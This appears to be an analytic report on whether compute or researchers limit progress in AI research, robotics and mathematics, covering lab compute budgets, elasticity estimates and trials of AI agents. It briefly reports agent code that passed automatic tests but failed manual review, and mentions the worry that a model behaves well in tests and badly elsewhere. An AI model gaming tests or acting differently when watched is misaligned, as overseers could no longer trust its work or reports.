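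Estimates of how many researchers face this problem vary. Trišović and colleagues found that 78 per cent of the models scientists adopted from 2019 onwards were open. Use of closed models started from a much lower level but grew by 423 per cent a year between 2020 and 2023, compared with 24 per cent for open ones. *Position* (2025), a paper on language models in healthcare, searched preprints from all fields up to June 2024 and found 6,198 that named a specific language model in the title or abstract. Of these, 63 per cent named a closed model, some alongside an open one. The two results are compatible because Trišović and colleagues included the many older vision models that scientists still use, while *Position* counted papers that named a model whether or not they used it.

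Even when the models are open, the companies that release them influence what other people study. Gururaja and colleagues call this a "software lottery", in which a research idea does well partly because existing software suits it. One interviewee said "things that software makes easy, people are going to do". A shared model saves a project most of the compute it would otherwise need, but only if the project can use that kind of model. Some interviewees feared that this leads to more small improvements and fewer new approaches.

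Lambert and Brand measured how concentrated this reliance has become. Alibaba's Qwen models were the basis for 1 per cent of new adaptations of open language models in January 2024 and 69 per cent in February 2026. Decisions by one company about model sizes, languages and training data therefore affect a large share of later work. However, people have changed models quickly before. Meta's models accounted for 44 per cent of new adaptations in August 2024 and only 11 per cent in February 2026. If Alibaba stopped releasing models, most people could probably move to another developer's. They would be in more trouble if every large developer stopped, because few of them could train a replacement. (These figures cover hobbyists and companies as well as researchers.)

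Defenders of open models reply that relying on them is better than having no comparable model, which is the alternative for most groups. The interviews support this. Some researchers said that new students used to need about six months before they could do useful work and now need a few weeks. Open models are also easier to adapt. Scientists adapted the model in 40 per cent of the cases where they adopted an open one, compared with 18 per cent for closed ones.

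Starting from models that others trained lets more groups take part in research, but it limits what they can study, because the developer has already chosen the data and design. A group can fine-tune Qwen in an afternoon, but it can't find out how Qwen would have turned out with different training data unless it trains another model.

### Robotics needs data from machines

Developers of language models could start with text already on the internet. Training a robot's policy, the program that turns camera images and instructions into movements, requires examples of which motor commands worked in which situations, and few such records exist. People usually make them by steering a robot through a task repeatedly. Each hour of data takes at least an hour of a person's time and an hour on a robot that can break. Neither more GPUs nor a better coding agent speeds this up.

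Simulation is one way around the problem. A simulator is a program that calculates how a robot and the objects around it would move. It can run many virtual robots at once and faster than real time, so researchers can use compute to produce data. In production function terms, simulation makes it easier to substitute compute for physical data.

In March 2025, NVIDIA released GR00T N1, a model for controlling humanoid robots. Its engineers used a small number of human demonstrations to generate 780,000 simulated movement sequences in 11 hours. Recording the same amount with real robots would have taken 6,500 hours. According to NVIDIA, the model performed 40 per cent better when trained on both simulated and real data than on real data alone. NVIDIA sells both the chips and the simulation software, so an independent test would be more convincing. The comparison also doesn't show how much the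 model would have improved if NVIDIA had spent the same money on more real demonstrations.

Walking on firm ground is fairly easy to simulate, but simulators are less reliable for tasks like folding a shirt or pushing a plug into a socket, which depend on friction and on how soft materials bend. A policy can learn to exploit an error in the simulator and then fail on a real robot. Researchers often vary the simulated friction, weights and lighting at random so that the policy can't rely on any one set of values. This takes more compute and helps only if the real values fall within the range they chose.

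Robotics researchers also start from models that others trained. A vision-language model, trained on images and text from the internet, can already recognise a mug and interpret the instruction "put the mug in the sink". Researchers train it further on robot data until it can produce movements as well as words.

For *π0.5* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence started from a vision-language model and built a policy to tidy kitchens and bedrooms, using about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in about 100 homes. Most of the training examples came from other sources, including other kinds of robots and the internet, and the policy did worse without the data from other robots. Its performance in unfamiliar homes improved with the number of homes in the training data. With about 100, it performed close to the level of a version trained in the test homes.

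Because so much knowledge came from other sources, this experiment needed only 400 hours of household data, and a better vision-language model might reduce that number further. But the researchers still had to take robots into about 100 homes, and tasks unlike tidying up would presumably require new recordings.

Epoch AI argues that compute currently limits general-purpose language models more than data does, partly because developers can use models to generate more training material, though particular applications can still run short of data. It also expects physical research and development to advance proportionally less than digital work by 2030. This applies to robotics, because even a policy trained entirely in simulation needs a test in the real world. A group checking whether a change has raised a policy's success rate from 80 to 85 per cent needs about 460 attempts with each version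 before the expected difference is twice the typical error from chance. At two minutes per attempt, the test takes about 31 hours of robot time. The group would need more robots to finish sooner, whereas Stockfish's developers can speed up their tests by borrowing more computers.

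## Frontier language models: can researchers replace experiments?

Developers of large language models can run nearly all their tests on computers, while robotics researchers also need robots. But language model tests take so much compute that work on frontier models, the most capable at a given time, is the usual example of research that depends on compute.

Nobody can reliably work out on paper whether a change to a model will improve it. Researchers have to train one model with the change and one without it, and compare the two. They save compute by using small models, but some changes help large models far more than small ones, so a small test can mislead. Tests also need more compute as models grow. If a laboratory tests each idea at one per cent of the size of its next model, and then makes that model ten times as large, it needs ten times the compute to run the same number of tests.

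A laboratory with more or better researchers might need fewer experiments, because the researchers would choose each one more carefully. AI systems can now do some of the thinking that researchers do. If thinking can replace experiments, a laboratory with capable AI systems could speed up its research without buying more chips.

### How laboratories divide their compute

AI laboratories use most of their research and development (R&D) compute for work other than the final training runs of the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, they took R&D spending from stock-market filings and estimated the cost of the final training runs. The last column is calculated from their percentages.

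| Company and period | R&D compute | Share for final training runs | Other R&D compute per dollar of final training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

Some of the other compute went into producing artificial training data or training models that the companies never released, rather than into experiments. The figures also measure spending, not operations. GPUs often sit idle between experiments, so the gap in operations is probably smaller than the gap in dollars.

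The OpenAI total is uncertain too. According to Epoch AI, press reports put the company's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users and $1 billion for research, with the last figure being one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed the cost was spread over two years, so that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research in 2024. It added this to the training figure because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two. On these numbers, serving users took about 26 per cent of OpenAI's compute spending, final training about 7 per cent and other R&D about 66 per cent.

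A larger share of compute has since gone to serving users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and users in 2025. Its total compute grew about 4.5-fold that year, so its R&D compute still roughly tripled. But if its largest training runs grew at the industry's usual rate of about four times a year, OpenAI could run fewer experiments at a given fraction of the largest run's size than it could the year before.

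Anthropic published more recent accounts when it filed to go public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. After allowing for free access to Claude, at least $5.93 billion, or 66 per cent, went to training, research and internal use of its models. Internal use includes running Claude as a tool for staff, and the filing does not separate it from experiments or final training.

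In the same period, Anthropic brought in almost seven dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers. It also said that customers wanted more compute than it had. Anthropic could presumably have made a good deal of money by using some of its research chips to serve customers, so its managers must expect that research to be worth even more.

Smaller companies might avoid many experiments by copying the leaders, either from their papers or by training on their models' output, which is called distillation. Existing models would then replace some experiment compute, much as a pretrained network does for a university group. MiniMax seems to fit this explanation, since it devotes the highest share of the three to final training, and Anthropic accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. However, Denain and Wu find that MiniMax's share drops to about 12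 per cent without the training of its video models, though this understates the share because they could not remove the experiments for those models. Z.ai, another follower, devotes about as small a share to final training as OpenAI does. Copying may save some experiments, but it evidently doesn't remove the need for most of them.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to find out what a laboratory would do if compute became scarce, which budgets alone don't show. They estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The data contained 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

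In logarithms, the earlier rule that compute per researcher is proportional to (w/r)^σ becomes a straight line with slope σ:

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

K is research compute, L is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Each company has its own constant, so the estimate depends on changes within companies over time. If compute per employee (K/L) rises by a larger percentage than w/r, σ is above 1. The estimate of σ was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so compute and researchers appear to be strong substitutes.

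In their second model, the input is no longer compute but the number of experiments the laboratory can run near the size of its largest models:

E = x · K / T

T is the compute used to train released models. The factor x allows for experiments smaller than those models, so x is 1,000 if researchers can learn what they need from a model a thousandth of the size. With E as the input, the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would make experiments and researchers perfect complements, meaning that extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

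Both results can come from the same records, for example those of a hypothetical laboratory where wages stay constant, x is 1, and research compute always equals training compute.

| | First year | Last year |
|---|---|---|
| Price of compute | 1 | 1/4 |
| Staff | 1 | 2 |
| Research compute | 1 | 64 |
| Training compute | 1 | 64 |
| Research compute per employee | 1 | 32 |
| Near-frontier experiments | 1 | 1 |
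| Price of one such experiment | 1 | 16 |
| Experiments per employee | 1 | 1/2 |

If we treat compute as the input, σ is 2.5, because its price fell by a factor of 4 and the lab used 32 times as much per employee (4^2.5 = 32). If we treat experiments as the input, σ is 0.25. Each experiment needs 64 times the compute at a quarter of the price, so it costs 16 times as much, but the lab only halved the number of experiments per employee (16^0.25 = 2).

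Spending on research compute rose eight times as much as spending on wages, whichever input we choose. In the first calculation, the input became cheaper and the laboratory spent a larger share on it, so the laboratory must have used compute to replace people. In the second, the input became more expensive and the laboratory still spent a larger share on it, which makes sense only if people could not replace experiments.

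Whitfill and Wu give an argument for each model and have better data for the first. But if the first model were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate of σ, yet the estimate changed completely. That change favours the second model only if the measure of experiments is sound.

### The fixed ratio of research to training compute

No company publishes its annual research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They call research compute their coarsest variable and acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

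Whitfill and Wu measured training compute from published models, so their assumption amounts to one dollar of research for every three spent on final training. Denain and Wu's later estimates for OpenAI imply about nine dollars of other R&D compute for every dollar spent on final training, a ratio about 28 times as high. Work that isn't experimental explains some of the difference, but far from all of it.

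This error need not affect σ. If the ratio had been nine in every year, each company's constant in the equation would absorb the correction and the slope would stay the same. The ratio could also differ between companies, as long as it was stable within each one. But the estimate of σ could be wrong if the ratio changed over the decade. Suppose research compute in the invented laboratory had grown 8-fold while training compute grew 64-fold. Compute per employee would have risen fourfold and experiments per employee would have fallen 16-fold, and both calculations would give a σ of exactly 1.

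The spending reports don't show whether such a change took place, because they cover only about a year for each company. Five or six years of one laboratory's records of R&D compute and final training runs would be more useful than another company's figures for one year.

The fixed ratio causes another problem for the second estimate. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, and experiments per employee can change only when the number of employees does. The estimate near zero therefore means that staff numbers hardly varied with relative prices after controlling for training compute, and it provides no independent evidence about how many experiments anybody ran. The second equation also accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in research compute per employee, which is weak support for it because training compute is,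 by assumption, on both sides of the equation.

The other data are rough too. Staff numbers include people in sales and operations, some wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the researchers had to guess which GPUs each company used. When a successful model brings in new investors, a laboratory can buy many more chips, and this tends to happen in years when chips are getting cheaper anyway. The equation would also wrongly attribute that whole increase to the lower price.

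Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with several changes to the data and method:

| Version | σ with compute as the input | σ with experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for cause and effect | 2.77 | 0.13 |

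They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case. That is true of the right-hand column, although the fixed ratio affects all of those estimates in the same way. In the left-hand column, the different compute prices put σ below 1, which makes compute and researchers complements. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it cannot rule out a σ below 1. The finding that compute and researchers are substitutes depends heavily on the measure of compute prices and the years included.

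In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, called these findings inconclusive. The evidence supports no stronger conclusion.

### Faster progress on the same chips

Whitfill and Wu wanted to know σ because it affects whether AI could keep speeding up its own development while the number of chips stays the same. They imagine an AI system that can do everything a human researcher does. Better algorithms then have two effects. They are the result the laboratory wants, and they also let it run more copies of the system on the same chips:

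L = H + A · M / c

L is now all research labour, H is the human researchers, A is the efficiency of the software, M is the compute available for running AI researchers, and c is the compute one copy of an AI researcher originally needed. As A rises, L rises, and the extra labour can raise A again.

To see how far this goes, we can use the formula from the section on chess engines, in which software efficiency grows at the rate θ · A^(−β) · I^λ. The research input I now depends on both compute and labour, with σ as the elasticity of substitution and a as the weight on compute. The returns to research effort are again r = λ/β. Rewritten in these terms, the conditions for progress to keep accelerating without limit are:

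| σ | Condition |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − a) · r is above 1 |
| Below 1 | β is below 0 |

(The first two rows assume that β is positive.)

When σ is above 1, extra labour can replace the missing compute, so the only question is whether ideas get harder to find faster than the growing workforce can find them, and r has to be above 1. When σ is exactly 1, the fixed amount of compute reduces the benefit of extra labour, and r would have to be above 2 if labour and compute have equal weights. Erdil and colleagues' interval for r in computer vision includes values on both sides of each threshold, so it would not settle either case. Their estimate for chess is below 1 and meets neither condition.

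When σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research input, however many AI researchers there are. Progress can then keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier (a negative β). Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because even a fixed team of humans would then make faster and faster progress.

These conditions concern acceleration without limit, so they can give a misleading impression of what would happen over a few years. With equal weights and one unit of each input to start with, unlimited labour multiplies research input by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)). The limits are:

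- at σ = 0.5, a factor of 2
- at σ = 0.8, a factor of 16
- at σ = 0.9, a factor of 512

A σ of 0.9 formally rules out endless acceleration but still allows a much larger increase than most laboratories could use in a few years, while a σ near zero, as in the second model, allows almost none. Whether σ is 0.2 or 0.9 therefore matters more for a practical forecast than whether it is slightly above or below 1.

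### Learning from small experiments

Tom Davidson summarised the debate over a compute bottleneck in a LessWrong post. The debate is mainly about the factor x, which is how much researchers can learn from small experiments before they have to run a large one.

OpenAI's 2024 spending gives a sense of how much test size matters. The money it spent on R&D compute other than final training runs would have paid for about nine repetitions of those runs. If all of that money had gone into tests and the GPUs had worked equally efficiently, it could have bought about 900 tests at a hundredth of the size, or 9,000 at a thousandth. Shrinking the tests from a hundredth to a thousandth increases their number as much as buying ten times as many chips would.

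Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, which is reasonable if AI systems are no better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. If AI systems become better at this, the number of useful experiments can grow without extra compute. Progress could then continue until x stopped rising, even if research labor and compute were perfect complements. A fixed supply of chips is therefore a severe limit only if results from small models are poor predictors of results from large ones.

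### Gains that depend on scale

Small models seem to be poor guides to the size of an improvement. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made language-model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the individual improvements to try to reproduce that gain, but could account for less than a factor of 100 in small models.

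The researchers measured each improvement by its *compute-equivalent gain*. If an old method needs ten times as much compute as a new one to reach the same performance, the new method's gain is 10. They removed one modern feature at a time from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most features had a gain of less than 2.

The gains from different features also overlap. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from the change of basic design described below, predicted a total of 21.7, but the measured gain from all of them together was only 7.9. A laboratory that tests ideas one at a time can therefore overestimate their combined effect. Testing combinations takes more compute, because even five possible changes have 32 combinations.

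Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains depend on scale. They compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of neural network that processes text one piece at a time. A modern Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at the lower of two performance levels and 29 times as efficient at the higher one. By contrast, the improvements to Transformers since 2017 helped small and large models about equally.

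At the amount of compute that notable models used in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, their extrapolation gives these gains over the LSTM:

| Change | Gain | Does it depend on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 times | yes |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | yes |
| Other improvements together | 2.6 times | no |
| All of them | about 3,360 times | |

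The first two changes account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale, which counts doublings. With only 10¹⁶ operations of compute, however, total algorithmic progress might have been a factor of just 20, less than the factor of 32 reported for ten years of hardware progress. University groups that train small models from scratch have therefore gained much less from new algorithms than large laboratories have.

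The result also means that a measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which design is used for comparison. Suppose a laboratory trains larger Transformers every year with mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each piece of text and doubles efficiency at every scale. The laboratory's efficiency appears to grow by about 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. The apparent growth involves no new inventions and comes entirely from using more compute with a design whose advantage over the LSTM grows with scale.

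These figures rest on a long extrapolation, so the general pattern is more convincing than the exact multipliers. The largest Transformer in the tests had about 29 million parameters, and the estimate for 2023 involves roughly a million times as much compute as the smallest runs used to fit the trend. The LSTM might also have done better at large scale if researchers had spent years tuning it, as they did with Transformers. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in scaling between the two designs by 25 per cent in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. They did not test improvements in training data, which may explain part of the remaining factor of 6.5 between their total and the 22,000.

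### Finding an improvement before it pays off

Researchers may be able to discover an improvement without huge experiments, even if its gains grow with scale. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests, the modern Transformer was already about eight times as efficient as the LSTM at only 10¹⁵ operations. The four A100 chips from the section on language processing could perform that many operations in about two seconds. A small test would have shown that the Transformer was more efficient, but not that it would be hundreds of times more efficient with more compute.

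Other improvements could be harder to recognise in small experiments. Given the usual fourfold yearly growth in compute, the 63 per cent figure means that the Transformer's advantage more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. A new method might improve on an old one at the same rate but be only half as efficient at 10¹⁶ operations. A researcher who tested it at that size would probably reject it, yet at 10²² operations it would be more than 50 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that such methods may exist, but their experiments did not find one.

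A careful researcher could still spot this crossover with little compute. Tests at 10¹⁴, 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ operations would show the new method catching up, and the trend would suggest that it would soon overtake the old one. Optimists expect this kind of thinking, choosing which tests to run and interpreting the pattern, to replace compute, and it works as long as the trend continues.

The second change in the table above is a case where a trend from small models misled people. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues used experiments on fairly small models to recommend how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more training data, but they recommended too little data. Later researchers attributed the error to the small models, the method of counting parameters, and one of the training settings. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion,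 a rule now called Chinchilla scaling.

The two rules give similar results at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues tested but different results at larger ones. By 2023, according to Gundlach and colleagues, a developer following the older rule would have needed 3.7 times as much compute for the same performance, though it is unclear how many developers followed it. Two of the three suspected causes of the difference were errors of method, so better researchers might have avoided them with the same chips. The third was the size of the experiments, which more thinking could not have changed.

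### What laboratories would discover if chips were scarce

If past algorithmic improvements worked best with growing compute, a long chip shortage might slow algorithmic progress as well as the training of larger models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two formulas for a model's capabilities. In the first, capabilities equal A · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. In the second, capabilities equal T times the smaller of A and T, so better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them.

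Suppose algorithms (A) and compute (T) both start at 10, so capabilities are 100 under either formula. If both rise to 100, capabilities rise to 10,000 under either formula. But if only A rises to 100, capabilities rise to 1,000 under the first formula and stay at 100 under the second. Algorithms and compute have grown together for more than a decade, so it is hard to tell from records of leading models alone which formula is closer to the truth.

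Cunningham and colleagues regard the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues as conclusive evidence against the first formula. That conclusion seems a little strong given how small the tested models were, but the second formula is deliberately extreme, and the truth could be much more moderate.

They also offer a more hopeful explanation. Laboratories may have found algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected more compute every year and looked for methods that would use it. They had little reason to look for ones suited to a fixed supply of chips. In a long shortage, human researchers or AI systems might focus on getting more out of small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Economists call this *directed technical change*. Past data can't show how well it would work, because the leading laboratories have not yet faced a long period without growth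 in compute.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill proposed experiments as the remedy in their 2025 article, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The most direct experiment would take place inside a laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and experiment compute, then measuring their progress. Random assignment would avoid the problem that successful laboratories buy more of everything.

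The trial would also be expensive, because a team with too little compute wastes its researchers' time and a team with too much takes chips from others. They suggest replacing human labour with AI labour to reduce the cost, or just asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The managers' answers would be opinions, like those in the earlier surveys, but they would compare equal changes in the two inputs. A trial lasting a few months would still miss most of the effect of directed technical change, because researchers need time to find methods suited to a smaller supply of chips.

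## Research done with AI agents: training code, alignment and mathematics

An AI agent can write code, run experiments and suggest what to try next, whereas a pretrained network gives a research group a better starting point and leaves the rest of the work to people. Researchers have measured the effect of agents by running trials that compare tasks done with and without AI, timing agents on a fixed task, estimating how much of a laboratory's work AI leads, and asking people how much faster they have become. The results differ widely, partly because most of these methods measure only a part of research.

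### Speeding up part of a project

Suppose a fraction f of a project, counted by the time it used to take, becomes s times as fast. The whole project then becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. The term 1 − f is the time that the unchanged work still takes, and f/s is the time left for the accelerated part. If half the work goes ten times faster, a project of 100 days takes 50 + 5 = 55 days, and the speed-up is about 1.8. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

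| Share of the work affected | 3 times faster | 10 times faster | 52 times faster | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.82 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.14 | 3.57 | 4.64 | 5 |
| 95% | 2.73 | 6.90 | 14.6 | 20 |

Once an agent is a few times faster than a person, the number of tasks it can do matters much more than further gains in speed. By the same formula, anyone who reports doing the same kind of work four times as fast is implying that AI has taken over at least three-quarters of what used to fill their time.

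A good tool can make research compute-bound. Suppose a 100-day project consists of 50 days of programming, 30 of thinking and 20 of waiting for GPUs. An agent that doubles the speed of programming cuts the project to 75 days, while GPUs twice as fast cut it only to 90, so the project is tool-bound. If the agent instead makes programming ten times as fast, the project takes 55 days. Doubling the agent's speed again would then save only two and a half days, while doubling the GPUs' speed would still save ten.

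The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that people keep doing the same tasks. Researchers gain more than it predicts if they read papers while an agent writes code, and less if they have to check everything the agent produces, because checking is new work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that human code review became a bottleneck at the company when agents began producing more code.

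### Controlled trials

In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 programmers who had contributed to large open-source projects for several years. The programmers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Most chose the editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") reports that tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected to be 24 per cent faster, and afterwards they still believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster.

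The speed result applies to models that are now far out of date and people who knew their code so well that they needed little help. The error in the programmers' own estimates is more worrying, because much of the later evidence consists of such estimates.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but programmers' growing enthusiasm for AI made the sample less representative. In a February update, METR (2026) explains that some developers chose not to take part, and that participants withheld tasks on which they expected AI to help most, since they might have had to do them without it. METR also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which may have discouraged people from joining. It concluded that its new estimate was probably a lower bound on the benefit. The missing people and tasks seemed to be a minority, which limits the error, but they probably included the keenest users of AI.

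Speed is also useful only if the work is good enough to keep. When METR (2025) ran an agent on a few of the tasks from the first trial, the agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Counting passed tests would therefore have overstated how much of the work the agent had finished.

### Code that trains models

The largest measured gains come from a task with a fixed goal and an automatic score. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

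Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that real training would not speed up as much. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all started from the same code. But it covers work that is ideal for an agent, because the agent can tell within minutes whether a change has helped.

The 52 measures how fast the finished code runs, whereas s in the bottleneck formula measures how fast the researcher's work gets done. If a researcher spends 5 per cent of her time on such optimisation, an agent that takes over all of it makes her only about 5 per cent faster. But if the agent's changes let her real experiments run twice as fast, the tool has replaced compute, because she gains as much experiment compute as if the laboratory had doubled her chips.

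Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research work overall is done by AI. Its index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

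These shares can't be put straight into the formula. If the 26 per cent now took no time and nothing else had changed, research would be 1.35 times as fast. If AI also made another 64 per cent twice as fast, research would be about 2.4 times as fast. The true gain therefore depends mostly on how much AI speeds up the large middle group, where people and AI work together, and the index doesn't measure that. These shares may also include work that people would never have done without AI, which adds to AI's share without saving any time.

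The index relies on Anthropic's own records, such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements, and that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent is too large to result only from a change in how Claude rates the records, but the exact share is much less certain.

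### Alignment and open-ended questions

Research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, ranges from small experiments to questions that nobody knows how to test. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project on one of the more testable questions, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The project measured results on a scale from the weak model's own performance to the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Researchers want a method that brings the strong model close to the top of that scale using only the weak model's supervision.

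Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. Agents running on Claude then closed 97 per cent. They proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with one another. Their work took 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 per agent-hour.

The agents had about ten times as many working hours as the two people, if those people worked 40-hour weeks. Some of the agents' success may have come from trying more things. Anthropic gives only a total for compute spending, so it is unclear how much went to running the agents and how much to training the models in their experiments. A fairer test would give people the same budget for experiments. The method the agents found didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

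Those scoring rules probably explain much of the result, because having a number to improve makes an alignment question similar to the training-code task. Many alignment questions have no such number, because the worry is that a model may behave well in every test and badly elsewhere.

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on less clearly defined questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate. The original authors may also be hard to please when somebody else answers their question, though they are best placed to notice a poor experiment or a conclusion that doesn't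 follow.

Repeating existing research is much easier for agents. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI system can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic, success rates rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly 100 per cent 15 months later. The difference between reproducing a paper and writing a good one is largely the ability to decide what to do next, which Anthropic has also tried to measure.

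One test used 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. Models were shown the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5's answer was better in 51 per cent of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64 per cent. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' answers were better only about 20 per cent of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, the best model would beat the researcher about 42 per cent of the time, so it would often be useful as a second opinion but would make worse choices than the researcher if it decided alone.

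### Mathematics and theory

In 2016 a chip shortage would have made no difference to most mathematical proofs. That changes when an AI system looks for the proof.

Epoch AI tested AI systems on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In its FrontierMath Erdős runs, the systems solved 2 of 68 problems within a fixed budget, and reportedly 5 across attempts that cost more than $220,000 in total. That is at least $44,000 per solved problem, most of it presumably spent on failed attempts. Some of these problems had been open for decades, so whether the price is high may depend on how much people want the result.

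More money helps because an AI system can try the same problem again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Attempts | Chance of a solution, p = 0.1% | Chance of a solution, p = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 64% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 87% |

When success is rare, doubling the number of attempts almost doubles the chance of solving a mathematics problem. The elasticity with respect to inference compute is therefore close to 1, and a laboratory with more chips solves more problems of this kind. The elasticity drops towards zero once a solution is nearly certain.

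Tool quality has no natural unit, but the same formula can express it in terms of inference compute. A model with a 2 per cent chance of success per attempt does as well with 50 attempts as a model with a 0.1 per cent chance does with about 1,000. The better model therefore needs about 20 times less inference compute on this problem, provided that an attempt uses the same amount of compute with both. The factor will differ for other problems, and for some there is none. If a proof needs an idea that the weaker model never produces, that model's chance per attempt is zero, and more attempts won't help.

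Real attempts aren't independent either, because a model that has failed 50 times may keep making the same mistake. One could use Epoch's runs to estimate how fast the returns fall. For example, if the fixed budget had been a tenth of the total, spending ten times as much would have produced two and a half times as many solutions, an elasticity of about 0.4. But a set of attempts may also include different models and methods, so some of the gain could come from better tools.

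Making many attempts at a proof also requires a way to find the correct one. If the proofs are formal, meaning written in a language that a computer can check line by line, a program can reject the incorrect ones. If they are in ordinary mathematical prose, a mathematician may have to read 100 plausible arguments from 100 attempts. The mathematician's time then limits progress, and more chips would only add to the proofs waiting to be read.

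Theoretical work that doesn't end in a proof is further from automation, because no program checks whether a definition of "deception" is useful or whether a model of an economy leaves out what matters. Agents can still speed up the reading, the algebra and the search for counterexamples, so by the bottleneck formula the gain depends on how much of a theorist's time these tasks take.

### How much faster a whole laboratory becomes

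Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their value.

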